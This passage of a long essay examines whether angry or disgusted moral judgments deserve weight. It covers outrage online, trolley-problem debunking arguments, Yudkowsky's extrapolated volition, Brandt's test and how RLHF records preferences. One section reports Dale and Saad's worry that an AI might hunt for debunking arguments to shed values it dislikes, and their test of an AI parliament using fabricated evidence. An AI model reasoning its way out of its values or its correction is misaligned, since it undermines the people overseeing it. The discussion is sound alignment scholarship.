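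Readers also overestimate how angry people are when they post. In *Overperception of Moral Outrage in Online Social Networks Inflates Beliefs About Intergroup Hostility* (2023), Brady and colleagues contacted Twitter users soon after they had posted about politics, asked how outraged they had felt, and had other people judge the same posts. On average, readers saw more outrage than the posters reported, and the gap was larger for readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. In further experiments, seeing posts whose outrage readers tend to overestimate led people to think that a whole network was angrier and more hostile than it was. Some posters may have understated their anger to the researchers, so the true gap could be smaller.

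The platform also influences which posts people see. Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for users with the most recent tweets from the accounts they followed. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of the most recent ones. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Anyone who used popularity to measure what people value would partly be measuring what the algorithm promotes.

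Sometimes people are angry about a wrong that never happened. *Misinformation Exploits Outrage to Spread Online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) examined over a million links on Facebook and about 44,500 tweets, and found that unreliable sources provoked more outrage than trustworthy ones. In experiments, the 1,475 participants were also more willing to share outrage-provoking misinformation without reading it first. A thousand furious posts about the restaurant owner might all depend on one false report. They would still show that the people posting object to employers cheating workers, but they would be almost no evidence of whether he did so.

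### Reading values from public text

These findings matter to anyone who tries to learn what people value from what they write in public, whether by reading it or by training a program on it. The number of angry posts is a poor guide to how many people are angry. The Pew Research Center reported in 2019 that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets by American adults. Sampling people instead of posts would correct for this imbalance, but not for likes that encourage people to sound angrier than they feel.

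The words may not show which emotion the writer had, either. In Giner-Sorolla and Chapman's comparison of the two violent men, people's ratings of the men on anger words and disgust words had a correlation of .95. When the ratings used pictures of angry and disgusted faces instead, the correlation was only .36. *What makes moral disgust special?* (2018) adds that people may express disgust to signal their own moral intentions while feeling something else. So a program that gave less weight to every post containing the word "disgusting" would discount many people who are angry about fraud or cruelty, along with those who share Tom's reaction to the kiss.

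Ignoring angry posts altogether would be worse. In October 2017, millions of people used the phrase "me too" online to say that they had experienced sexual harassment or assault, and many of them were angry. Removing the angry posts would have lost a lot of testimony about how common such treatment was. A reader would do better to separate what people say happened from what they want done about it, and to look for other evidence of the event. Even then, the reader will miss anyone in the dishwasher's position who is angry but says nothing in public because he can't afford to lose his job.

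## Whether an emotional origin discredits a moral judgment

If we could prove that disgust produced Tom's verdict on the kiss and anger produced Ruth's verdict on the wages, some philosophers would say we should give both verdicts little weight. They would be making a debunking argument, an argument that a belief loses its support because of what produced it.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there. But you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have worked just as well if Australia had no baobabs. Similarly, a successful debunking argument would give Tom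 a reason to withdraw his verdict, but it wouldn't show that the kiss was permissible.

An emotion is like the pill only if it would have led to the same verdict whether or not anyone had done wrong. Calling a judgment emotional doesn't show that this condition is met.

### The man on the footbridge

In the case philosophers have argued about most, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. You are on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large stranger. If you push him off, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley and save the five. Most people think it would be wrong to push him, but most also think the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five workmen onto a track where it will kill one.

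The psychologist Joshua Greene thinks emotion explains the difference. On his dual-process theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death causes a strong emotional reaction that overrides a calculation of costs and benefits. The thought of steering the trolley doesn't, so people follow the calculation. Greene and colleagues tested the theory in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001) by scanning the brains of two groups of nine people while they considered more than 50 short dilemmas. In the "personal" dilemmas, someone could directly cause serious bodily harm to a particular victim. The rest were impersonal or had nothing to do with morality, such as a choice between two paths for a turnip harvester. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas, while areas associated with abstract reasoning were more active during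 the impersonal ones.

People who approved of the harm in personal dilemmas also took longer to answer than those who disapproved (6.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.0), as if they had to overcome a feeling first. But Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that the personal dilemmas included cases like pushing a hateful boss off a building to get rid of him. Almost everyone rejected these very quickly, which lowered the average time for disapproving answers. When Greene's team later left such cases out, they found no reliable difference. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the original data in 2009 and concluded that they contradicted the prediction that approving would take longer.

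The choice of dilemmas also makes the brain scans harder to interpret. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas. A majority thought that only 5 of the 19 personal dilemmas used in both experiments involved a choice, as the footbridge case does, between producing the best outcome and obeying a moral prohibition.

In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) accepts that the 2001 response times don't support his theory, but complains that Berker neglects better evidence. In a 2008 experiment, people did a distracting task while considering moral dilemmas. The task slowed them down when they approved of a harm for the greater good, but not when they disapproved, which suggests that approving takes more deliberate thought. However, Berker thinks the theory predicts that the task would make people approve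 less often, and it didn't.

In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgments* (2007), Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues tested six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for emotion. In personal dilemmas, these patients were more willing to harm one person for the greater good than 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza object that the six also had damage to an area that Greene associates with reasoning, so a loss of emotion may not fully explain their answers. Participants' answers may also differ from what they think is right, because the researchers asked them what they would do. But Greene says two other laboratories tested similar patients and confirmed the theory's predictions.

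Together these experiments make it plausible that emotion is part of why most people won't push the man, but they don't show that those people are mistaken. Berker notes that many patients with this kind of damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives, so it would be odd to treat their answers as the standard for everyone else.

### What Singer and Greene conclude

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, argues in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that we shouldn't trust our reaction against pushing. For most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could only hurt each other at close range, such as by hitting or strangling. He thinks we therefore developed immediate emotional reactions to that kind of violence, but not to killing someone by throwing a switch. To Singer, it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only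 became possible two hundred years ago. Greene similarly argues that our feelings against harmful trade-offs often respond to things that don't matter morally. He thinks philosophers who defend strict duties and prohibitions mostly invent reasons for what they already feel.

Singer also thinks this counts against reflective equilibrium, since the method begins with judgments like the one about the footbridge. Folke Tersman gives the usual reply, that wide reflective equilibrium can take account of evidence that some judgments are unreliable.

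### Berker's reply

Berker first rejects three arguments for giving these feelings little weight. The crudest is that emotions are bad and reasoning is good, which just assumes that emotions are unreliable. The second is that emotions work by quick, inaccurate shortcuts. Berker replies that we usually identify an inaccurate shortcut by comparing its results with the right answers, and people disagree about the right answers in ethics. The third is that our reaction to violence at close range evolved for conditions that no longer exist. Berker replies that our inclination to choose the best overall outcome presumably owes just as much to evolution.

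Berker thinks the best argument is that people who object to pushing are responding to something morally irrelevant, such as how close they are to the victim. But this argument needs a moral premise about what is relevant, and brain scans can't provide one. If closeness is irrelevant, it is a bad reason for a judgment whether the person making it is upset or calm. He therefore thinks the neuroscience contributes nothing to the argument, though it may suggest where to look for the features people respond to.

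It is also hard to say what those features are. In a case devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a revolving tray in the trolley's path. You can save them by turning the tray, but the tray will hit and kill a bystander. This counts as personal harm by Greene's original definition, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Perhaps people object to pushing the man off the footbridge because it would use him as a means of stopping the trolley. If so, it is much less obvious that they are responding to something irrelevant.

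Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise, but denies that this makes the science useless. He gives the example of research showing that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. To conclude that some of those decisions are unfair, we also need the moral assumption that race should be irrelevant. But without the research, we might not know that race was affecting the decisions.

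Greene is right about this, but his example doesn't show that emotional judgments deserve less weight. The decisions are unfair because they depend on race, whether the jurors were afraid of the defendant or calmly applied a false theory about people like him. Research can discredit a judgment by showing what it depends on, but we learn much less from being told that it was emotional.

### Two conditions for a successful debunking

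Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, say that anyone who wants to debunk a belief has to show both that the suspect process is the main basis for the belief and that the process is defective, for instance because it is a poor indicator of right and wrong. If a defective process has only a small influence, we should perhaps be a little less confident in the belief, but we needn't give it up.

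Kumar and May think that arguments against large classes of moral beliefs nearly always fail, either because the influence they point to isn't the main basis for those beliefs or because it hasn't been shown to be defective. For example, the wording and order of questions are clearly bad reasons for a moral judgment. But Kumar and May cite an analysis of studies that found such effects, in which about 80% of people's judgments stayed the same. Incidental disgust also has too little effect to be the main basis for most moral beliefs. An emotion about the act itself may well be the main basis for some, but then we can't assume that it is defective.

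Whether a process is defective depends a lot on the details. Kumar and May imagine a parent who punishes her child for making her angry. From that description alone, it is hard to see how the child could learn anything about morality. But if the parent regularly gets angry about lying, stealing and hurting people, the child will learn quite a lot.

Kumar and May have more hope for arguments about pairs of similar cases. If someone judges two cases differently mainly because of a morally irrelevant difference, at least one of the judgments is unjustified. They mention a study in which judges granted about 65% of parole requests after a meal and almost none just before one. If hunger explains this, the judges weren't treating similar prisoners alike. Hungry judges may be too harsh, as people often conclude, or well-fed judges may be too lenient. Kumar and May add that one study would not be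 enough evidence. Other researchers have suggested that the order in which courts hear cases may explain the pattern.

Their point about the judges also applies to the trolley problem. Greene and colleagues (2009) found that people object more to an intentional killing when the killer uses the force of his own muscles. Suppose the use of muscular force were the only reason people judged the footbridge and switch cases differently, and that it was morally irrelevant. We would then have to judge the two cases alike, but we could do that either by approving of the push or by condemning diverting the trolley. Singer needs a further argument to show that we should push.

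### The kiss and the withheld wages

Tom felt disgust, but it may not be the main basis for his verdict, since disgust often comes after disapproval, as May argues. We could test this by asking him about two men who don't disgust him, perhaps an elderly couple holding hands in a hospital ward. If he condemns them just as firmly, his verdict probably depends on something else, such as what his parents taught him. A debunking argument would then have to show that their teaching was a bad guide, not just that his disgust was unreliable.

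Suppose Tom has nothing against the elderly couple, so disgust is probably the main basis for his verdict on the kiss. We still have to show that his disgust is defective. We could argue that it depends on the sex of the couple, and that this makes no moral difference, but Tom thinks it does. He would have to give up his verdict to accept our premise, so the argument gives him no independent reason to change his mind.

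It would be better to start with examples that Tom already accepts as mistakes, such as disgust at Dalits or at interracial marriages. He can agree that these reactions were no guide to wrongdoing without first agreeing with us about the kiss. He would then have to explain why a similar disgust at two men kissing is more reliable. If he can't, he should stop treating his disgust as evidence against the kiss. He may still have other arguments against it, which he would have to defend separately.

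Ruth might condemn an employer for withholding wages even when she isn't angry, in which case anger may not be the main basis for her verdict. But suppose it is, because her only principle about employment is that the contract decides everything. If an innocent explanation would calm her down, her anger depends on whether the owner deliberately kept what he owed. That is plainly relevant to whether he did wrong, so tracing her verdict to anger doesn't debunk it. Her demand that he lose his restaurant is easier to debunk, since a parking fine or what happened to the dishwasher afterwards may have strongly influenced it.

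Comparing similar cases could still challenge Ruth's judgments. She might buy shirts from an overseas factory that also withholds wages, and feel nothing when she reads about it. Kumar and May cite research by Jay Musen suggesting that people treat a drowning child nearby differently from starving children abroad merely because of distance. If distance is also the only reason Ruth judges the two employers differently, she has to change one of her judgments. She could decide that the restaurant owner did nothing wrong, but she is much surer of his guilt than of the factory's innocence, so she has good reason to condemn the factory too. Without the debunking argument, she might have kept assuming that her lack of anger meant the factory had done nothing wrong.

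Greene has also proposed a more general rule, that we should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotion when a problem is unfamiliar, meaning that we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience with it (Dale 2020, *Neurons and normativity*). This might favour Ruth over Tom, because people have been cheating each other for a very long time, while Tom may never have known a gay couple. But some cruel practices are also very familiar. A man who has enforced caste rules all his life has plenty of experience with them, but that doesn't make his disgust at Dalits more reliable. Kumar and May doubt that our moral feelings are generally badly suited to modern problems, since people can learn new emotional responses from experience.

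### Why concern for suffering would be in trouble too

If an emotional origin were enough to discredit a judgment, we would also have to discard the judgment that the five workmen's lives are worth saving. The fact that five is more than one is not in itself a reason to save anybody, and someone who didn't care about other people could know it and still do nothing to help.

Greene's own research suggests that emotion may be involved when people decide to push. A 2004 study combined 32 new participants with nine from the earlier experiments. It found that activity in the posterior cingulate, a brain region associated with emotion, predicted approval of harming one person for the greater good. Greene suggests that the emotions behind prohibitions are like alarms, while those involved in weighing benefits are more like a currency. Berker replies that Greene's only evidence for this contrast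 is how he feels when he considers the cases. Even if the contrast is real, Greene would have to explain why the alarm-like emotions are less trustworthy.

Compassion also has evolutionary roots. Kumar and May list it with loyalty and a concern for fairness among the traits that plausibly helped our ancestors and their groups survive. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have argued that evolutionary explanations undermine selfish values but not a concern for everyone's good. Natural selection does explain why we care about our children much better than why we care about strangers on another continent. Reasoning may have led people to extend their concern to strangers, but they must already have cared about somebody. The argument for extending it also depends on the premise that distance and kinship don't matter, which is itself a moral judgment.

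Joyce goes further than Singer and argues that evolution undermines all our moral beliefs, since natural selection would have favoured useful beliefs whether or not they were true. Sharon Street thinks this is a problem only if moral truths are independent of what people think and feel. Kumar and May reply to such sweeping arguments, following Katia Vavova, that if we set aside every moral belief, we have no idea what morality requires, so we can't tell whether evolution led us towards it or away from it. To criticise Tom's disgust, we have to keep trusting some other judgments, such as that it is wrong to make people miserable for no reason.

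These arguments matter much less if we only want to describe what Ruth values, since she cares about the dishwasher even if evolution entirely explains why.

### Debunking arguments in the hands of an AI

An AI trying to act on human values would have to decide what to do with arguments like these. Dale and Saad discuss arguments about evolution, but an AI could use arguments about emotion in the same ways. It could discard the values that the arguments count against, or give those values less weight. It could also become less sure of its moral views in general and start to take seriously values it had dismissed. Dale and Saad point out that an AI can't avoid these decisions just by doing what people want, because people may want it to correct values that have a bad origin. If it extrapolates from their preferences, the arguments could change which preferences it starts with, whose preferences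 it includes, and which extrapolations it counts as coherent.

The greatest danger is that the AI will apply a debunking argument too broadly. Dale and Saad imagine training an AI to reject bias in favour of our own species because the bias comes from tribal feelings. The AI might then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. An AI that learned to ignore Tom's disgust because it is an emotion might go on to ignore Ruth's anger, and eventually everyone's compassion. Dale and Saad also warn that an AI could look for debunking arguments against values it would rather not have. Hiding the arguments probably wouldn't help for long, since a sufficiently capable AI could work them out.

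They conclude that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, and that people should be able to correct it. A safe AI could become dangerous by responding badly to a debunking argument, and a good response won't fix an AI that is already dangerous. They suggest a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. As a test, researchers could give the members fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly bigger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. If the rules required unanimity, the parliament would pass the test as long as one member voted against the killing.

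This caution makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic, but keeping existing values can also hurt people. Suppose an AI helps run Tom's town, where most people share his verdict. If it refuses to question that verdict, it may help the town stop the two men from kissing in the park. Dale and Saad acknowledge that their parliament is less suitable when delay is dangerous, as in combat or on a motorway. The park case is different because the AI could keep Tom's verdict in its record of his values, note that disgust may have produced it, and still refuse to help the town enforce it.

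## How extrapolation proposals and AI training treat emotional judgments

Yudkowsky's proposal starts from whole minds, including their anger and disgust, and doesn't require people to be calm when they judge. It relies on the extrapolation to change whatever people would want changed. The companies that train today's language models start from much less, mostly text and records of which answers people preferred.

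Yudkowsky includes emotions in his proposal because he thinks people who want to give an AI a short list of moral principles forget how much emotional psychology a human listener brings to it. If people have hundreds of drives and an AI gets only ten of them, it will ignore the rest. It might, for example, keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. He therefore wants the AI to use detailed models of people's minds to work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together.

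### Knowing more and thinking faster

More knowledge helps most when a judgment rests on a mistake. Tom may believe that boys who see two men kissing are more likely to become gay. If he learned this is false, he might care much less about what happens in the park. Ruth might learn that the owner had paid in advance, or the calm customer might learn what the dishwasher had gone without that month.

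Some people don't want to know more. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred, who thinks the diamond is in box A, refuses to consider that it might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls such a volition muddled, meaning that it contradicts itself. Tom's volition could be muddled in the same way if he refuses to hear anything about gay people's lives but would be horrified to learn that his remarks had driven his nephew away.

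But Tom may not be mistaken about any fact. If someone asks him what harm the kiss does, he may say that it does none and is simply revolting. He could still learn something about himself, such as that the same kiss between a man and a woman would not have bothered him, but he would probably say that was obvious.

Yudkowsky illustrates faster thinking with someone who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, he would find a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. The extra thought improves his plan, but he still wants the banana. Extra thought could do more for Tom if it exposed a conflict between his verdict and something else he believes. He might notice that he calls the kiss unnatural but doesn't object to spectacles or frozen peas. He would then have to drop or refine his principle about unnatural acts, and a cleverer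 Tom would also be better at refining it.

Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. The talk would change his mind because he presumably cares about more than revenge. An argument can change Tom's mind only if it appeals to something he already cares about, such as fairness or his nephew's happiness.

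### Being more the people we wished we were

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes one day to hate nobody. Fred may not admit his motive. In the fullest version, he says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but the AI finds the hatred by looking inside his mind. The AI also predicts that his wish to stop hating would grow stronger over the years, and that with less hatred he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve.

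So Fred's own wishes count against the killing, just as Tom's would count against his disgust if he were embarrassed by it. But suppose Tom is proud of his disgust. He thinks it is an excellent reason to condemn something, and he hopes his sons will feel it too. Yudkowsky adds that an extrapolation should include only the desires that people would want it to include, but if the AI asks Tom whether his disgust should count, he will say yes.

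The procedure could even make his prejudice worse. Tom may feel he has grown soft and wish the kiss revolted him as much as it would have revolted his grandfather. If so, becoming more like the person he wishes he were would make him feel more disgust.

A defender could reply that pride often rests on other beliefs. Perhaps Tom is proud of his disgust because he thinks it protects families, and more knowledge would show him that it doesn't. He may also wish to be a fair man, and this wish may be deeper than his pride. This is plausible for many people, but it depends on what Tom wants. If he is consistent, well informed and proud, the first three clauses give no reason to remove his disgust.

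The designer could solve this by extrapolating people's compassion and leaving out their hatred and disgust. Yudkowsky considers a version of this and rejects it, because the decision that compassion is good and hatred is bad also comes from somebody's mind. He would rather extrapolate everyone's ability to make such decisions than build in his own. This is sensible, since a designer who thought all anger was harmful could delete Ruth's anger along with Fred's hatred. But what happens to the two men in the park would then depend on what people like Tom would decide.

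Yudkowsky also relies on something close to disgust to reject bad outcomes. When people worry about what an extrapolation might produce, they imagine something horrible and think, "Yuck, I don't want that to happen." He replies that an extrapolation works through the part of them that says "Yuck", so it should reject the same outcome. But the same kind of reaction can also count against a better future. He says that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled in disgust from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that.

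This makes it hard to decide who should check the result. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He suggests choosing someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would be less likely to reject a good future because it was strange. But whoever chose the judge would already have decided which kinds of disgust to distrust.

### Growing up farther together

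Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include people's predictable interactions, especially those that make them nicer, rather than treat each person as deciding alone. This gives the AI another way to change proud Tom, one that doesn't require him to have wished for the change in advance. In some of his possible futures, Tom lives next door to a gay couple for 20 years, gets to like them, and is no longer proud of how he used to feel.

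In other possible futures, Tom spends those years with friends who admire and encourage his disgust. Ruth might join a union and become more certain that the owner did wrong, or manage a restaurant and come to think of late wages as normal. The AI has to decide which of these influences to include. Yudkowsky says it may decide that some, such as trash-talk television, aren't worth extrapolating. But it is supposed to base that decision on what people would want, and proud Tom may want to grow up with the friends who agree with him.

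If Tom's plausible futures lead to different verdicts, Yudkowsky says there is spread in Tom's volition. When there is too much spread, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open instead of guessing. This is better, but it isn't neutral in practice, because if the town already bans the kiss, leaving the question open may leave the ban in place.

### Combining Tom's wishes with other people's

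The AI acts only where extrapolated wishes cohere, which means roughly that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Yudkowsky says a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. He also says that coherence increases when people support their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". Tom's disgust would therefore add weight to his wish, as would a theory of unnatural acts he had developed to defend it. But the two men presumably feel strongly about being left alone, which would add weight to their wish too.

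Yudkowsky partly withdraws this rule later in the same document. He had been confusing the question of how the first version of the AI should work with the question of what kind of world would be nice to live in. He decides that the rules about coherence and influence belong mainly to the second question, because building them into the first version could make its mistakes harder to correct. So it is unclear how much the strength of an emotion should count in the first version.

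He is optimistic that kindness will do better than hatred when wishes are combined. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both loved everyone. This seems right when two groups hate each other about equally, but it is less reassuring when a majority despises a small minority. The majority's wishes then add up too, as they would if 900 people in Tom's town wanted the two men to stop kissing.

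Yudkowsky accepts that something like this could happen, and imagines a case where only 20% of people care about being nice and the other 80% vote to exclude them. He won't let the programmers rule this out in advance, because he thinks that would amount to taking over the world. In his view, they may refuse to start the AI or give a Last Judge an off switch, but they may not steer the result.

Arbital describes a later safeguard in which the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes, then check whether the result was acceptable under the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If it wasn't, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard others' welfare if given unchecked power. That would exclude Tom if he didn't mind what happened to the two men, but it might not if he worried about them and sincerely believed that a ban would do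 them good.

Hatred can also gain influence through bargaining. Arbital suggests resolving disagreements with something like a parliament, in which members use their limited influence on whatever matters most to them. In one version, if the members can't agree, a randomly chosen member decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who wants other people to suffer. Suppose 1% of members want this, and the others value a good world at 1 and the world the 1% would create at −100. If the talks fail, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. They would therefore give the 1% almost anything to reach an agreement. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback.

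### Brandt's repeated exposure to the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a narrower test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people would rationally desire. He called his test cognitive psychotherapy, though it isn't any particular kind of therapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. A desire or aversion is rational if it would survive this process, and irrational otherwise.

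Brandt excludes several methods that real therapists use, because he wants only facts and logic to affect the result. Nobody may sway the person with prestige, rewards, punishments or evaluative language, or artificially relax him. So we couldn't tell Tom that his disgust is ugly, or help him relax before he thinks about the kiss. We could only have him repeatedly picture who the men are and what they are doing.

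Brandt's later definition also counts a desire as rational if careful exposure to the facts would produce it, even if the person doesn't have it yet. The indifferent customer, for example, might come to want the owner to hand over the wages if he repeatedly and vividly pictured the dishwasher explaining to his landlord why he can't pay the rent. Rawls's calmness condition doesn't address a concern the customer hasn't yet felt.

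Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, lists four sources of desires that Brandt thinks reflection might remove: false beliefs, advertising or cultural bias, generalizing from untypical examples, and severe deprivation in childhood. Two of these could apply to Tom. He may have learned his disgust from other people without ever knowing a gay couple, or he may be generalizing from one unpleasant man, as someone might fear all dogs because one bit her. But Piper doubts that reflecting on where a desire came from always removes it. Someone who wants to be rich because she grew up poor may remember her childhood, congratulate herself on how far she has come, and still want to be rich.

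Brandt himself says that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing will remove them, and by his definition these desires are rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. The definition would make an alcoholic's craving rational if it survived full knowledge that he had lost his family and his job through drinking. Tom's disgust would be rational too if he had learned it at the age of four and no exposure to the facts would change it.

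Sennett suggests a third category, so that a desire is irrational if the facts would change it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if they wouldn't affect it. Tom's stubborn disgust would then be non-rational, which seems a better description. Ruth's wish that the owner pay up would be rational if vivid facts about the unpaid month strengthened it. This improves the test, but it still depends on how a person happens to react. A bigot might become more hostile the more he learned about the people he hates. As Sennett points out, Brandt never asks whether someone reacts to the facts as they should.

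Repetition is also a problem because people get used to things. After picturing the kiss 200 times, Tom might feel nothing, even if he hadn't learned anything that counted against his disgust. Ruth might stop being angry about the wages for the same reason. In her chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper objects that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning, and that his test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones instead of rational desires from irrational ones. She also says the procedure assumes that thinking is worth more than intuition or emotion, though she considers this much bias acceptable because rational discussion requires it.

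### Whether a calmer self would still see the wrong

Yudkowsky objects to Fred's decision partly because Fred would repudiate it if he hated Steve less. We could try the same test on Ruth. Suppose she wishes she were a less angry person, and the AI predicts what she would think of the owner if she were. If she would still condemn him, her verdict doesn't depend on her anger. If she wouldn't, the test seems to show that her verdict was a mistake, like Fred's decision.

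But if the contract principle is her only one, she might change her mind just because only her anger had made the unpaid month seem wrong to her. Fred and Ruth would both have dropped a judgment when they became calmer, but only Fred's judgment was mistaken.

People can recognise many wrongs without anger if they have another way to do so, such as a memory, a principle or sympathy for the victim. They are most likely to miss a wrong when an extrapolation removes their anger before they have worked out what it was about. This could happen to Scheman's Alice, who realised she was angry only after talking to other women in a group, if the AI made her more patient before she joined.

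The order of the steps therefore matters. Yudkowsky already wants the AI to ask which desires a person would want to count before it asks what kind of AI the person wants. The AI could also let Ruth learn more and talk to the dishwasher while she is still angry, before reducing her anger. By then she might have found a principle about paying people for their work, which she could keep after the anger was gone. Tom could likewise learn more while he still felt disgust, which might help him find a real wrong if there were one.

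The AI could also ask whether the calmer Ruth can explain her change of mind to the angry one. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person's current self. If the calmer Ruth says the owner had already paid, the angry Ruth will probably accept this at once. If the calmer Ruth can say only that it no longer bothers her, the angry Ruth has no reason to agree. This check isn't decisive, because angry people sometimes reject good explanations, but it would catch some cases where the calmer self had merely stopped caring.

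### What a preference label records

Developers first train language models on enormous amounts of text, including much that people wrote in anger or disgust. They then adjust the models using examples of good answers and, in many cases, human preferences. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters rank several answers to the same request, developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those rankings, and they then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

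Suppose a user asks whether a restaurant owner may hold back a month's wages. Answer A condemns him, and answer B says there are two sides to every story. Ruth, a rater, picks A, still furious about the dishwasher. Another rater calmly picks A because B is badly written. In the basic form of the method, each rater's record contains the request, the two answers and the choice. Neither record shows that Ruth was angry or that the other rater was thinking about style.

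A reward model can't recover raters' emotions from their choices alone. It is commonly trained by giving answers A and B scores *a* and *b*, and setting the probability that a rater prefers A at 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41, whether those 60 were furious, disgusted or bored.

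Comparing two answers removes some stray emotion. If the request is revolting, a rater may dislike both answers more, but if this lowers both scores by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change. Comparison doesn't help if only one answer provokes the emotion. Suppose Tom compares a warm description of the two men's relationship with a cold one. If the warm one disgusts him and he marks it down, the reward model will learn to score the cold one higher.

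A developer who wanted to know how much this matters would need to collect more than raters' choices. Raters could report how they felt and why they chose as they did, or judge some of the same pairs again on another day. Without such information, nobody can later apply Rawls's condition, or any other rule that depends on what the rater was feeling, to the data.

### Brophy's comparison with reflective equilibrium

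Brophy argues that AI training already resembles wide reflective equilibrium. He compares the raw text from the first stage of training to people's unexamined moral reactions, the curated examples and human preferences to considered judgments, and the model's learned tendencies to moral principles. He counts the developer's written rules, along with much else, as background theories. He likens repeated feedback and retraining to adjusting judgments and principles until they agree.

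The comparison is useful because it shows that a developer chooses what a model learns from, much as a philosopher chooses which judgments to start with. But it is weakest on considered judgments. Brophy says the philosopher's filter removes judgments made in haste, under duress or from self-interest, and he mentions Rawls's requirement of calm. He then treats preference data as having passed through a similar filter, but doesn't say how anyone would know whether the raters were calm. A rater who has to get through hundreds of comparisons in a day may also judge in haste.

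Ruth's considered judgment is also about a different question from her preference. It is about whether the owner did wrong, while her preference is about which of two answers is better. She might think he did wrong and still prefer the answer that explains both sides, because she thinks an AI shouldn't lecture people. Inferring her moral views from her choice would then give the wrong result, even if she was calm when she chose.

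Brophy acknowledges that philosophers filter judgments to find those that are likely to be reliable, whereas companies mostly want their models to behave acceptably, sometimes to avoid a scandal. He proposes assessing the filtering by checking the data for diversity and bias and documenting how they were collected. These checks could show that most of the raters came from towns like Tom's, but they would show which answers disgusted the raters only if somebody had asked them.

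Brophy also suggests a score for how well a model's judgments agree with its principles and with ethical theories, and a procedure for revising the principles when the score stays low. The score could expose a model that condemned one employer for withholding wages and excused another for doing the same. But proud Tom has made his principles fit his disgust, and a model that had learned his outlook might score well for consistency. Brophy's best safeguard against this is the background theories, which should have independent support from fields like psychology and law. Someone still has to choose those theories and notice when they conflict with what the model has learned.

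Brophy thinks a model's lack of feeling limits its empathy but may protect it from some kinds of partiality. Adding a component that detects emotion might help the model notice what matters to people, such as a family's grief as they make decisions about a dying relative. He warns that this could also lead to "empathy theater", in which users mistake a sympathetic tone for understanding.

### Written principles and calm answers

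Some developers replace part of the human feedback with feedback from another AI. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers according to a written list of principles. A critic model then uses the principles to choose between answers. No human rater's anger can directly affect this choice, but the critic learned what words like "harmful" and "offensive" mean from text that people wrote, often while they were upset. Brophy mainly objects that the developers write the principles and the model's judgments about particular cases can't change them, whereas in reflective equilibrium such judgments can lead to changes in the principles.

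The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 comes closer to what Edward wants, at least in how it tells Claude to reason. It asks Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. It also tells Claude to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, such as opposition to murder and torture, as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, even if the argument seems convincing. This gives intuitions some protection from clever arguments, much as he wanted for the person who feels uneasy about a skilful argument for doing something.

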